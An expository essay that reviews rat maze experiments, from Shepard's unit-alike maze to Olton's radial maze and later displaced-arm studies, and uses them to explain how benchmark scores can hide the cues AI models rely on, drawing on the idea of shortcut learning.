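# Displaced-Arm Maze Experiments and What AI Capability Evaluations Measure

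## Cues in mazes and cues in benchmarks

A displaced-arm maze experiment tests how an animal finds its way. The experimenter moves part of a maze that the animal has begun or learned, then records whether its next choices depend on the moved parts or on their original places in the room. In the classic 1976 experiment, the psychologists Olton and Samuelson moved the arms of a maze while rats were partway through it. The same reasoning applies to artificial intelligence, where developers and researchers judge systems largely by their test scores. A model, like a rat, can choose correctly for reasons that the test's designers never considered.

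### The Michigan floor

Researchers had misjudged their own mazes long before 1976. In the 1920s John F. Shepard, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, built one out of repeating units so alike that a rat should have had no way to tell them apart. In each standard unit, the same turn led onward and the other led into a blind alley. After several of these came an exceptional unit, where the correct turn was reversed. In principle, a rat could use kinaesthesis, the sense of its own movements, to run a certain distance and then turn the other way. Shepard (1929) reported in *An Unexpected Cue in Maze Learning* that his rats learned the maze easily, and that kinaesthesis could not be the reason, because when he put them in partway along, they explored briefly and then found the exceptional unit with almost no errors.

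So the units differed in some way that Shepard could not see. His student Curtis (1936) describes the search in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*. Shepard raised the walls to cut off the view of the room. He ran the rats in darkness, straightened the walls, bent them the other way, then took the maze apart and rebuilt it with the panels shuffled. To control for scent, he wiped the alleys with water, then turned the linoleum squares at the junctions through 180 degrees, so that any trail to the true path would lead into the blind alley. Apart from a few hesitant trials in the dark, the rats ran as well as before. Then Shepard swapped the piece of floor just before the exceptional junction with the matching piece from the previous unit. All the rats seemed confused, and many made the exceptional turn one unit too early.

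Shepard thought the rats were using sound to tell where they were. Their footsteps would resonate a little differently over each stretch of floor, and a rat could learn the sound of the right place.

Curtis tried to remove this cue, or at least weaken it. In his version the rat had to turn left at every junction except one, where it had to turn right. He started each rat two, three and four units from that junction equally often, following a complicated schedule. A rat that always ran the same distance before turning right could be correct on at most a third of its runs, and a rat that turned at random would be correct on about 15%. A score well above a third meant that the rat was detecting something about the place itself. Curtis then changed the floor.

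| Floor | Runs without error | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth concrete | 87% | 7 (leaving out one that never learned) |
| Rubber sheet over 1½ inches of sand | 82% | 7 |
| Bare sand, 1½ inches | 67% | the same 7 |
| Bare sand, 3½ inches | 65% | 9 (leaving out two that never learned) |
| Bare sand, 9 inches | 53% | 8 of those 9 |
| Suspended wire mesh | 46% | 11 |

The rows are not all comparable. The concrete group, for example, had already run other mazes for Shepard. Comparisons within one group of animals are more reliable, and they agree. Seven rats fell from 82% with the rubber sheet to 67% without it, and each of the eight rats that ran on both the 3½-inch and the 9-inch sand did worse on the deeper bed. Even on the 9-inch sand the average stayed well above a third, so sand made the cue harder to detect but did not eliminate it.

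It is still unclear which cue the rats used. They did best on the smoothest and hardest floors, which counts against touch. Curtis conceded that his data neither supported nor opposed resonance as the cue. The rats did worst on a stretched wire screen, though one might have expected it to resonate a good deal.

This work is probably the source of a well-known story. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation speech at Caltech, Feynman (1974) praised a "Mr. Young" who had tried in 1937 to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going back to the door where the food had been. According to Feynman, Young disguised the doors, the smells and the view of the laboratory before he found that the rats could tell by the sound of the floor, and he solved the problem with sand. Feynman complained that later researchers ignored him. Nobody could identify Young until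 Gwern, in *Feynman's Maze-Running Story*, traced the anecdote to Shepard's laboratory and, most likely, to Curtis. Feynman got the name wrong and the year slightly wrong, and Curtis's maze had junctions rather than a corridor of doors. The sand also worked less well than Feynman said. His complaint about neglect is more accurate, though Shepard was partly to blame because he published almost none of his maze research.

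### Cues on the maze and cues in the room

A cue is any feature of a situation that an animal or a model can use to choose correctly. Psychologists who work with mazes distinguish two kinds. Intra-maze cues, such as a scent trail or a mark on one arm, are on the maze and move with it. Extra-maze cues, such as a window or a lamp, are in the surrounding room and stay in place when the maze moves.

Whether a cue is intra-maze or extra-maze depends on what the experimenter moves. Curtis built some of his sand floors on a platform with rollers, so those floors moved with the maze and their cues were intra-maze. His concrete floor was the floor of the building. If he had slid the walls along it, whatever the rats detected in the concrete would have stayed in place and been an extra-maze cue, like a window.

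Researchers have studied cues from the room for as long as they have studied cues from the floor. Carr (1917) tested how much a learned maze habit depended on stable surroundings. According to Curtis's summary, rotating the maze badly disrupted the rats' performance, but rotating the canvas screen around it had no effect. By changing one thing at a time and watching for disruption, Carr could tell that something mattered, but not what the rats were using or which sense was responsible.

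### What a benchmark score supports

A capability evaluation is a test meant to measure what an AI system can do, such as write working software or answer medical questions. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let researchers compare systems.

A benchmark score can be an accurate count of the tasks a system got right, but people usually want to know how the system will do on tasks outside the benchmark. Using the score to predict this assumes that whatever the system relied on inside the benchmark will also be available outside it. Shepard's rats ran his maze almost without error. A psychologist who recorded those runs correctly and concluded that the rats had a superb sense of distance would have been wrong, and would have discovered the mistake only by changing the floor.

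Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, group failures of this kind in machine learning under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their simplest illustration is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well. When location no longer predicted the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the pictures by the shapes' location rather than their appearance.

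At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the right answer on every picture made in the same way, so testing on more of them cannot distinguish the rules. The common machine learning practice of randomly splitting one collection of examples into training and test sets has this problem, because the test set contains the same accidental patterns as the training set. To distinguish the rules, a tester has to break the link between the features, for instance by putting a star where the moons used to be.

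The definition depends on what the testers intended, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that the intended solution depends on who is judging. From here on, a shortcut is a rule that scores well on a test by using cues the testers did not intend. Whether the rule fails elsewhere is a separate, factual question. The answer depends on whether the cue is benchmark-local, meaning that it predicts the right answer inside one benchmark but not in the wider task the benchmark stands for. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, in part from a metal token visible in the image. This helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, but it helped little at new hospitals, where the system's performance was surprisingly low.

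The same paper describes rats that learned a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. They had appeared to be distinguishing subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. When the researchers controlled for odour, this apparent ability disappeared. The story comes from a personal communication to one of the paper's authors from Nicholas Rawlins, in whose Oxford laboratory it happened. It is a good illustration, but Shepard and Curtis are better evidence because they recorded what they changed and what the rats then did.

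Geirhos and colleagues draw a rule of caution from such cases, adapted from one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals. It says that researchers should not credit a system with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. This is a sensible default, and it settles who has to produce evidence, but it cannot show which rule a particular system is using. It can also make shortcuts seem less sophisticated than they are. If the Michigan rats really were listening to the floor, they had a remarkable ability that the maze was not supposed to measure, since they were making discriminations that Curtis called completely incomprehensible to a human.

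### Three ways to test for a cue

Suppose a shopper picks up the same tea every week. It comes in a green box and always stands at the left end of the shelf. Changing the shelf might show whether she goes by colour or by place, but watching her shop for more weeks will not. There are three useful ways to change the shelf, each with a counterpart in Curtis's experiments.

A conflict test makes two cues that normally agree point to different answers. If the shop swaps the green box with a red one from the other end, where her hand goes shows which cue she follows. Curtis ran the same kind of test by taking up his maze, shifting the rubber sheet by one unit and rebuilding the walls on top. The rubber from the exceptional unit now lay under the unit before it. He opened a way to the food from both units, so either choice was rewarded. The day before, 34 runs had the exceptional turn in the old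 place. After the shift, only 6 of 42 runs did, while 33 had it in the unit that now stood on that rubber. Rebuilding the maze could hardly explain this change by itself, since Curtis had earlier torn down and rebuilt the parts around the junctions to wash the floor, with only a slight effect.

When cues conflict, which one a rat follows depends on how good each cue is at the time. On the 3½-inch sand, Curtis slid the entire maze one unit along the room and moved the start and the exit the opposite way, so that the rats crossed the same stretch of room as before. Of 48 exceptional turns, 20 came at the unit that had been correct on the maze, where there was no longer any food, and 11 at the unit that now stood in the correct part of the room. The rats therefore followed intra-maze cues more often than room cues, but Curtis had hung gauze around the maze and lit every unit identically so that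 they could see nothing useful outside. The result might have been different in an open room.

A removal test shows which cue is needed by taking one away to see whether performance falls. For example, the tea company switches to plain white boxes, the tea stays at the left end, and the shopper either finds it or does not. When Curtis took the rubber sheet away, correct turns dropped from 30 out of 42 to 17. But removal results are easy to misread. A fall may come from surprise. The rats on the rubber floor got worse on their first night in darkness but were back to normal by the second, so they had not needed to see. If performance does not fall, the cue may still have been in use, with another available to replace it. The seven rats that lost their rubber sheet eventually recovered to 67% on bare sand, apparently by using some fainter difference in or beneath it.

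A forced-reliance test makes success possible only through one chosen kind of cue. If the shop reshuffles the shelf every night, place is useless and only the colour of the box can guide the shopper. Success then shows that this cue is enough. Curtis varied the starting points so that the rats could not rely on a fixed running distance, and the 82% on the rubber-covered floor shows that they could usually succeed using cues from the place itself. When Curtis mixed in some runs that began only one unit from the exceptional junction, correct turns on the ordinary runs fell from 306 to 277 out of 420, which suggests that the rats had been combining cues from the floor with a rough sense of how far they had come.

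A cue can be enough to guide an animal without being the one it follows. In an earlier study (1931), Curtis trained rats on sand under oilcloth, always from the same starting point, so distance was a reliable guide. Those rats ran their usual distance wherever he put them in the maze, and ignored the floor. The rats in the later study used a similar floor as a guide when distance was unreliable. Either experiment alone would have given a one-sided picture of what rats can do.

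Similarly, a model's high benchmark score doesn't show which cues the model is following, whether it could manage with others, or how well it will do on tasks that lack the benchmark's cues.

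## The displaced-arm experiment of 1976

In the Michigan mazes, the correct place to turn stayed the same from day to day, but Olton and Samuelson (1976), in *Remembrance of Places Passed*, gave rats a task in which the correct options changed after every choice. A rat had to collect food from eight places, in any order, without going back to places it had already emptied.

### The maze and its score

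The radial maze is a small raised platform with eight arms running outward like the spokes of a wheel. In the original maze, each arm was about four feet long and ended in a food cup that a rat could not see into from the platform. The experimenters put food in every cup and released a hungry rat in the middle. Returning to an arm after emptying its cup gained the rat nothing, so its best strategy was to enter each arm once.

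The score is the number of different arms the rat enters in its first eight choices. A perfect score is eight, but a rat choosing at random would not score anywhere near zero. Take any one arm. The rat misses it on a single choice with probability 7/8, and on all eight choices with probability (7/8)^8, which is about 0.34. So it enters that arm at least once with probability 0.66. The same is true of every arm, and the expected score is therefore

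8 × (1 − (7/8)^8) ≈ 5.25.

This baseline is arguably a little low, because rats tend not to go straight back to where they just were. In a Y-shaped maze, they switch arms about 80% of the time without training (Leising and Blaisdell, 2009, *Associative Basis of Landmark Learning and Integration in Vertebrates*). A rat that never re-entered the arm it had just left, but otherwise chose at random, would average 8 − 7 × (6/7)^7, or about 5.6.

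Olton and Samuelson's rats did much better than either figure. The 1976 abstract gives their average as more than seven. Later accounts put it at 7.0 or 7.9. Olton, Becker and Handelmann (1980) explain the difference in *Hippocampal function* by reporting that the rats took about 10 tests to reach an average of 7 and about 30 to reach 7.9. At 7.9, a rat repeats an arm roughly once in ten tests. A rat choosing at random would visit all eight arms without a repeat about once in 416 tests.

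Three further experiments in the 1976 paper examined the rats' repeat visits to arms. Rats were slightly more likely to re-enter an arm when they had made more choices since first visiting it. Olton and Samuelson attributed this to interference from the choices in between rather than to the passing of time. The rats did not seem to confuse an arm with its neighbours.

To score well, a rat has to tell the arms apart and remember which ones it has entered since the test began. Olton and colleagues describe an experiment that separated these two abilities, using a maze with 17 arms. Eight arms held food at the start of every test, and the other nine never did. After the rats had learned this, the experimenters cut the fimbria-fornix, a bundle of fibres connecting the hippocampus with other parts of the brain. By the end of testing, the rats hardly ever entered the nine arms that never held food,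 so they could still tell one arm from another. But they kept going back to cups they had emptied minutes earlier, and on the eight arms that had held food they did little better than chance. Rats with the same damage also scored near chance on the ordinary eight-arm maze, but there the experimenters could not have told from the score alone which ability the rats had lost.

### Scoring well without remembering places

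A healthy rat's score of 7.9 is ambiguous too, since a rat could get it without remembering any places. The simplest way is to always take the next arm to the left, which scores eight every time.

Rats can run on habit. Leising and Blaisdell describe a 1908 experiment in which Carr and Watson trained rats to run down a straight alley for food, then shortened the alley by half and put the food in front of the new end wall. The rats ignored the food and ran nose first into the wall.

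Olton and Samuelson reported that their rats did not solve the radial maze by consistent chains of responses, and two later experiments support them. Yoerg and Kamil, psychologists at the University of Massachusetts, changed the size of the central platform. When the platform was larger, the rats went to a neighbouring arm more often, but their accuracy did not change. If their accuracy had depended on a turning habit, we would expect it to change when the habit did.

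In the other experiment, reported in *The sensory basis of spatial memory in the rat*, Zoladek and Roberts (1978) chose the first three arms for the rat. They fitted a door to each arm of a similar maze, opened three doors one at a time so that the rat had to visit those arms, and then opened all eight and let it choose. The three arms were sometimes neighbours, sometimes every second arm, and sometimes every third. A rat that just went round the maze from each arm to the next would score eight after three neighbours, but only seven after every second arm and six after every third, because it would re-enter arms it had already visited. The eight rats averaged over 7.8, and the spacing made no significant difference.

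Scent could also produce a high score. A rat might smell its own trail on an arm and avoid it, or smell which cups still held food, and in either case it would not have to remember where it had been. Olton and Samuelson saturated the maze with a strong odour, and their rats went on choosing new directions as before. This is a removal test, and it works only if the odour masked the trail, which is hard for people to judge by smell. Shepard had faced the same difficulty at Michigan, so he turned his linoleum round as well as washing the floor.

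The arms might differ by a scratch, a warped edge or a patch of rougher paint. A rat using these marks would still need memory, but it would be remembering particular arms rather than their locations. Building the arms to look identical gives little protection, since Shepard's units had also looked identical, and a strong smell would not hide such marks.

### Moving the arms partway through

Moving the arms controls for scent and marks at once, because both are intra-maze cues and travel with the arm. The control works even if the experimenter does not know what the cue is or could not detect it.

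Suppose the maze's eight arms, labelled A to H, stand in order in eight places in the room, numbered 1 to 8 clockwise. A rat enters arms A, C and F and eats the food there, so it has visited places 1, 3 and 6. The experimenter then interrupts the test and swaps A with B, C with D, and F with G. The three used arms now stand in places the rat has not visited, and three unused arms stand in places it has.

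| Place | Arm before | Arm after | A rat following places | A rat following arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (visited) | B | avoids it | may enter |
| 2 | B | A (visited) | may enter | avoids it |
| 3 | C (visited) | D | avoids it | may enter |
| 4 | D | C (visited) | may enter | avoids it |
| 5 | E | E | may enter | may enter |
| 6 | F (visited) | G | avoids it | may enter |
| 7 | G | F (visited) | may enter | avoids it |
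| 8 | H | H | may enter | may enter |

If the rat goes next to place 2, it is running down an arm that carries its own scent towards a part of the room it has not visited, as a rat following places would. If it goes to place 1, it is running down a fresh arm towards a place it has already visited, as a rat following arms would. Going to place 5 or 8 does not distinguish the two, because both the arm and the place are new. A rat with no memory would choose places 2, 4 and 7 as often as 1, 3 and 6, so the experimenter has to look for a clear imbalance over many choices.

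Olton and Samuelson's rats tended to choose by place rather than by arm. They tended to go to places they had not yet visited, even along an arm they had already used, and to avoid unused arms that now stood in visited places.

Accounts differ on exactly how the experimenters moved the arms. Some describe an exchange like the one above, while Zoladek and Roberts write that Olton and Samuelson rotated the maze in the middle of a trial. Either method gives the same predictions in this example, because turning the whole maze clockwise by one position would also move A to place 2, C to place 4 and F to place 7. Only a rotation keeps the arms in order. That would matter if the rats had followed the arms, because they might have recognised an arm partly by its neighbours. Since they followed places, either method supports the conclusion that neither scent nor marks on the arms guided them.

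Because this was a conflict test, later researchers could object that it had shown only which cue the rats preferred.

The result made the radial maze famous. The biographical entry *Olton, David (1943-1994)* calls the maze a symbol of animal cognition and takes the finding to imply that rats keep a list of several places in mind and remember which ones they have visited that day. The rats' high scores are evidence that they were remembering something, once turning habits and scent are ruled out as explanations. Moving the arms separately showed that the items they remembered were places.

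Exchanging the arms could show whether the rats remembered arms or places, but not how they recognised a place. A rat can know where it is without looking at the room by keeping track of its own turns, using the balance organs of the inner ear and the feel of its movements. A rat that did this would avoid places 1, 3 and 6 just as reliably after the exchange, because nobody had interfered with its sense of direction.

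### Rats without sight or smell

Zoladek and Roberts tested this by depriving the rats of their senses. They first trained eight rats on three versions of the task: free choice from the start, free choice after three forced visits, and the forced-visit version with a turn of the central platform. In the third version, the experimenters rotated the platform by up to a full circle with the rat on it, and the rat then chose among arms that had not moved. (Olton and Samuelson had moved the arms instead.) On some trials the platform did not turn, and the rat waited for about three seconds. This kind of control is a sham change, which repeats the interruption but leaves the cues as they were. How far the platform turned had no significant effect on the score.

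The experimenters then divided the rats into four pairs. They blinded one pair by removing the eyes, treated another with zinc sulphate, which damages the lining of the nose, did both to a third, and left the fourth alone. To check that the zinc sulphate had worked, they timed how long each rat took to find a bit of chocolate cookie buried in cork chips, and the treated rats became far slower.

After repeating the earlier tests, the experimenters added two meant to disorient a rat completely. Between the three forced visits and the free choices, they either spun the platform three full turns one way and two and a half back, or took the rat to its home cage in the next room for a minute and then put it back facing the opposite way.

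The table gives the average number of different arms in the first eight choices. The last column is the score expected from random choice. This score is slightly higher after forced visits, at 8 − 5 × (7/8)^5, because the first three arms are always different.

| Test | Blind | Blind, no smell | No smell | Normal | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, before treatment | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
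| Free choice, after treatment | 7.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| After three forced visits | 6.6 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| Forced visits, then a platform turn | 6.7 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Forced visits, then repeated spinning | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Forced visits, then a minute away | 6.2 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

Losing the sense of smell made almost no difference to rats that could see. Hearing did not seem to matter either. The experimenters played white noise on half of the trials in the first three tests, and in free choice the rats averaged 7.3 with the noise and 7.4 without it. The blind rats scored about one arm lower per test when they had to start with forced visits, and nearly two lower when the experimenters had also disoriented them.

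The most informative scores are those of the sighted rats after the spinning and after the minute away. If they had been relying on keeping track of their own turns, either treatment should have lowered their scores. They still scored 7.8, presumably because one look at the room was enough to find their bearings again.

The blind rats made 82 errors on the two disorienting tests, and 81 of them were re-entries into arms that the experimenters had made the rat visit. If a blind rat lost all track of its three forced visits but never repeated one of its own later choices, its five free choices would be five different arms out of eight. On average, 5 × 5/8, or about 3.1, of those arms would be new. Adding the three forced arms gives an expected score of about 6.1, and the blind rats scored between 5.9 and 6.2.

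Zoladek and Roberts suggest that the blind rats kept track of places by their own movements, though less precisely than they could have by sight. This fits the scores, since spinning a rat would have stopped it from using what it had tracked before the spin, but not from tracking its later choices. But a blind rat that worked its way round the maze from whichever arm it started at would produce the same scores and errors. Turning habits are therefore harder to rule out here than in the sighted rats, which did not need them.

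Each group had only two rats, so small differences in the table mean little. Before any treatment, the pair that became the normal group scored 6.9 on free choice, one arm fewer than two of the other pairs, and it later scored a perfect 8.0. The main statistical comparison is more reliable because it compares all four blind rats with all four sighted ones. But the difference after treatment still fell just short of significance on free choice (p = .06) and was clear only in the versions with forced visits.

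The design also can't rule out that the after-effects of surgery caused part of the drop, because no rat had an eye operation that spared its sight. Surgery is unlikely to explain all of it, though. On free choice, the blind rats were as accurate as the sighted ones up to the fifth arm and fell behind only when few unvisited arms remained. If they had merely been unwell, they would probably have done worse from the start.

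### One furnished room

The evidence therefore favours sight as the main way these rats recognised places, but Zoladek and Roberts limited that conclusion to their own laboratory. Their room, 3.8 metres by 3.2, gave the rats plenty of visual landmarks, with two windows, a door, a counter, a writing table, two high stools and a wastepaper basket. They had not supplied any steady sound or distinctive smells. They thought rats might use hearing or smell if the room had a constant source of sound or the arms held differently scented substances, particularly if the surroundings looked much the same in every direction.

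Olton and Samuelson's result has a similar limit. It shows that extra-maze cues controlled the rats' choices in the room where they had learned the task, but not how well they would have done elsewhere. Between the tenth test and the thirtieth, their average rose from 7 to 7.9. They may have been getting better at the task in general, by learning that an emptied cup stayed empty until the next test and that they should therefore go somewhere new, a skill they could have used in any room. Or they may have been learning the landmarks of one laboratory, which would not have helped them in another.

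Both explanations predict the same rise in the score and that the rats would choose arms by location after the arms were moved. To distinguish between the explanations, an experimenter would have to move the maze to an unfamiliar room and check whether the trained rats still scored 7.9 on the first day.

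## Rats rewarded for following the arms, and rats that could not see

The rats tested in 1976 chose by place when the arms were moved, but training had given them no reason to follow the arms instead. Each arm had always stood in the same place, so a rat that remembered arms would have collected as much food as one that remembered places. Olton and Collison (1979) raised this objection in *Intramaze Cues and "Odor Trails" Fail to Direct Choice Behavior on an Elevated Maze*. When rats can earn the same food by following either cue, their choices show which one they prefer, but not whether they could manage with the other. Testing that requires making the preferred cue useless for finding food.

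### Food that moved with the arms

Olton and Collison used eight rats and turned the maze after every choice. For one group, the food moved with the arms, so an arm that a rat had emptied stayed empty wherever it stood next. For the other group, the food stayed in the same places in the room, so a place that a rat had already visited had no food left, whichever arm now pointed there. The first group therefore took a forced-reliance test for cues on the maze, and the second took one for cues in the room.

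In the later blocks of testing, the room group averaged at least 7.6 different places in eight choices. The arm group averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 different arms over 30 days, when random choice would have given 5.3. The maze turned for both groups, so if the turning itself had confused the rats, the room group would have done badly too.

The arm group scored at chance, but its rats may have been following places as carefully as the room group did. Suppose a rat in the arm group never returned to a place it had visited. If the experimenters turned the maze by a random amount after each choice, the arm at the rat's next place would be equally likely to be any of the eight, used or unused. The rat would visit eight different places but, on average, only about 5.3 different arms, so it would run to an empty cup on nearly three of its eight choices.

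Either way, the rats failed to learn, even though a month of wasted trips gave them a good reason to switch to following the arms. This is stronger evidence than the 1976 exchange, in which the rats had no reason to switch. Olton and Collison cautioned that the cues in their room were easy to notice. Rats with less to look at outside the maze might have paid more attention to the arms.

### Arms that rats could tell apart

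Rats in another experiment from Olton's laboratory did learn to follow arms. Olton and colleagues describe a maze with four low-walled arms and a roof of grey-painted cheesecloth. The experimenters dimmed the room and lit the arms from inside, so they could see in through the cloth but the rat could not see out. Each arm had its own textures and visual markings. After every choice, the experimenters shut the rat in the centre and rearranged the arms, along with any food left on them.

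The rats needed about 50 tests to reach an average of 3.8 different arms in four choices. Random choice would average 4 × (1 − (3/4)^4), or about 2.7. Rats with fimbria-fornix damage fell back to 2.8, just as they had fallen to chance on the ordinary maze. Following the arms therefore seems to have needed the same kind of memory as following places.

This makes it hard to say which difference between the experiments held back Olton and Collison's arm group. The enclosed maze hid the room, made the arms distinctive and halved the number of arms to remember. Its rats may also have had more practice, since their 50 tests were more than the arm group had if that group took one test a day.

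An experiment from 1985 suggests that rats could learn about the arms even when they could see the room. Chamizo and two colleagues, in work described in the review *Spatial Learning* (Chamizo, 2002), put a three-armed maze in a large, well-lit room full of objects. Rats started from one arm and chose between the other two, one floored with black rubber and the other with yellow sandpaper. For some of the rats, only the floor indicated where the food was, and they learned to use it despite the landmarks around them. Their task was easier than Olton and Collison's in one respect, because the correct floor stayed the same from trial to trial and the rats did not have to remember which arms they had just visited.

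The same experiment helps explain how a rat can neglect a cue it is able to use. In a second stage, both the floor and the arm's direction in the room indicated the food. Rats that had begun with either cue did not learn the other, an effect psychologists call blocking. In a related effect, overshadowing, an animal that has two useful cues from the start learns less about one of them than it would from that cue alone. In 1985 the room cues overshadowed the floor cues but not the other way round, while a 1992 experiment found that each set of cues overshadowed the other.

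Overshadowing could plausibly explain the preference that Olton and Samuelson found. Their rats could use arms or places from the first day, and learning the places may have kept them from learning much about the arms. Overshadowing seems a less likely explanation for Olton and Collison's arm group, because places did not predict where those rats would find food. Arms with few distinguishing features, or too little practice, seem more likely explanations.

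Leising and Blaisdell cite a later experiment as evidence that rats can use cues on the maze if they have to. Psychologists at the University of Windsor in Ontario trained seven rats in an enclosed four-arm maze. Sometimes a different object stood at the entrance to each arm: a metal block, a funnel, a post or some hanging chains. At other times the arms differed inside, with a tunnel in one and hurdles in another. A rat visited three arms, waited several minutes while the experimenters rotated the whole set of cues, and then had to find the fourth. For most of the 72 sessions, the rats did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing, but their accuracy then rose to nearly 80%.

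The rats had learned how the arms were arranged relative to one another. They still found the last arm when the experimenters rotated the whole set, but when the order of the arms changed, their performance dropped almost to chance and they had to learn again. With further training, they could cope even when the order changed in the middle of every trial. So for a rat that follows arms, rotating the set and exchanging single arms can be quite different tests.

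Failure on a forced-reliance test is therefore harder to interpret than success. Olton and Collison's arm group did not learn to use plain arms within 30 days in a room full of landmarks, and the later experiments show that the result can depend heavily on those conditions.

### The same score with and without sight

When every animal succeeds, it is hard to know whether they all succeed in the same way. In *Interactions between response stereotypy and memory strategies on the eight-arm radial maze*, Dale and Innis (1986) compared 14 thirsty rats that collected water from the ends of eight arms. Four could see and had done about 20 trials before the experiment. Another four had done 12 trials with sight, lost their eyes in surgery, and then done about 10 more. The experimenters had blinded the other six before they ever saw the maze, then given them about 30 trials.

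The three groups performed almost equally well. On four ordinary trials, the sighted rats averaged 7.88 different arms in eight choices, the rats blinded after training 7.94, and the rats blinded before training 7.62.

They also moved about the maze in much the same way, with most rats going round from one arm to the next. Moves to a neighbouring arm made up 81% of the total for the sighted rats, 78% for those blinded after training and 98% for those blinded before it. Ten of the 14 rats went round in order on all five trials that Dale and Innis analysed for this. The high scores alone were therefore poor evidence of memory.

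After visiting every arm, 12 of the 14 rats stopped in the centre. One sighted rat usually took about a second between choices but waited 19 seconds before its ninth. A rat that was merely running in circles would have gone straight into an arm it had already emptied, as the other two rats did. The pause shows that most of the rats could detect the end of the round, but not how they did it. A blind rat might have smelled its own trail at the entrance to the first arm.

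### Removing the rat without turning the maze

Dale and Innis then interrupted the trials. As a rat left its third arm, an experimenter picked it up and shut it in a wooden box in the next room. The rat was back on the central platform about 90 seconds later. On half of these trials, the experimenter turned the maze 180° while the rat was away, and on the other half the maze stayed where it was. Each rat went through 16 trials of each kind.

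The experimenters also varied which way the rat faced on its return, to test whether rats relied on a habit of going round the maze. Suppose a rat had visited places 1, 2 and 3 and always moved on to the next place. If it came back facing as if it had just left place 3, it would go to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and find five full cups. If it came back facing as if it had just left place 7, it would go to 8, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and find only two. When the maze had not moved, the real rats found between 4.2 and 4.4 full cups on average, whichever way they faced.

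The rats went round the maze in order while that worked and stopped when it would have lost them water. On 116 of the unturned trials, they began with three neighbouring arms and then broke the pattern after the interruption. They averaged 4.37 new arms in their last five choices on those trials. If they had resumed the pattern from the arm where they restarted, they would have averaged 2.83. The blind rats did this as well as the sighted ones. Zoladek and Roberts could not rule out that their blind rats were just working their way round the maze, but Dale and Innis's result makes that explanation less plausible.

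The trials without a turn also served as the sham change for the trials with one. Interruption alone lowered the score. Over the last five choices, the rats found 4.8 or 4.9 new arms on uninterrupted trials and about 4.3 after time in the box. If Dale and Innis had compared turned trials only with uninterrupted ones, they would have blamed the turn for the whole drop. They also could not have known whether a rat that did badly after the turn had been misled by it or had forgotten its earlier choices during the 90 seconds away.

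### Scoring each trial by place and by arm

Once the maze has turned, a rat can enter an arm it has already visited in a place it has not, or the reverse. Dale and Innis therefore scored the last five choices of these trials twice, once by how many places were new to the rat and once by how many arms were. The maximum for each score is five.

Suppose a maze has eight arms, A to H, at places 1 to 8, and a rat enters A, B and C. The half-turn then moves every arm on by four places, so A stands at place 5, B at 6 and C at 7. A rat that follows the room perfectly will visit places 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which scores five by place. The arms there are H, A, B, C and D, of which only H and D are new, so it scores two by arm. A rat that follows the arms perfectly will enter D, E, F, G and H, now at places 8, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which scores five by arm and two by place.

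The conflict is this strong whenever no two of the first three arms face each other. Two opposite arms would trade places in a half-turn, so a rat following either cue would avoid both. The rats' habit of going round the maze helped, since they began with three neighbouring arms on 77% of the interrupted trials without a turn and presumably did much the same on those with a turn.

Two imperfect strategies are useful for comparison. By the same reasoning as for eight free choices, a rat choosing at random has an expected score by place of

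5 × (1 − (7/8)^5) ≈ 2.44,

and the same sum applies to arms. A rat that forgets its first three choices but never repeats a later one does better, averaging 5 × 5/8 = 3.125, again by either count.

| How the rat makes its last five choices | Score by place | Score by arm |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the room perfectly, after three neighbouring arms | 5 | 2 |
| Follows the arms perfectly, after three neighbouring arms | 2 | 5 |
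| Forgets the first three choices but repeats no later one | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| Chooses at random | 2.44 | 2.44 |

The real rats scored as follows.

| Trial | Sighted | Blinded after training | Blinded before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 4.94 | 4.88 | 4.79 |
| Rat removed, maze not turned | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Rat removed, maze turned: by place | 3.89 | 3.16 | 2.59 |
| Rat removed, maze turned: by arm | 2.80 | 3.33 | 3.83 |

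The sighted rats followed places, and the rats blinded before training followed arms. Each group's score for the cue it followed was well above the 2.44 expected from random choice, and its score for the other cue did not differ significantly from 2.44. The two groups had scored almost alike on ordinary trials, and an interruption without a turn had lowered their scores by about the same amount, so only the displacement showed that they were using different cues.

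The sighted rats scored 2.80 by arm, above the 2 that a perfect follower of places would have scored, but ordinary mistakes would have much the same effect as some attention to the arms. After three neighbouring arms and a half-turn, all three visited places hold unused arms, and so do two of the five unvisited places. If a rat following the room enters five different places, of which r are new, its average score by arm should be (5 − r) + 2r/5, or 5 − 0.6r. For r = 3.89, this is 2.67. With arms and places exchanged, the same calculation gives 2.70 by place for the rats blinded before training, which scored 2.59.

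Turning the maze did disturb both groups somewhat. Each group scored about 4.3 after an interruption alone but less than 3.9 after the maze was turned, even when scored by the cue that gave it the higher score. The rats may have relied slightly on the other cue, or they may have become less accurate because they noticed that something was wrong.

Dale and Innis did not identify what the rats blinded before training detected on the arms. They suggest scent trails, the feel of the surfaces, or sensations from the rats' own movements. Movement sensations are hard to reconcile with the finding that the direction a rat faced after its time in the box made little difference. Which of the other two cues the rats used affects what their score measures, because a rat that recognized arms by feel would still have to remember which ones it had visited, while a rat that followed scent trails would not.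 If these rats used scent, their score of 7.62 and the sighted rats' 7.88 came from different abilities as well as different cues.

### Rats blinded after training

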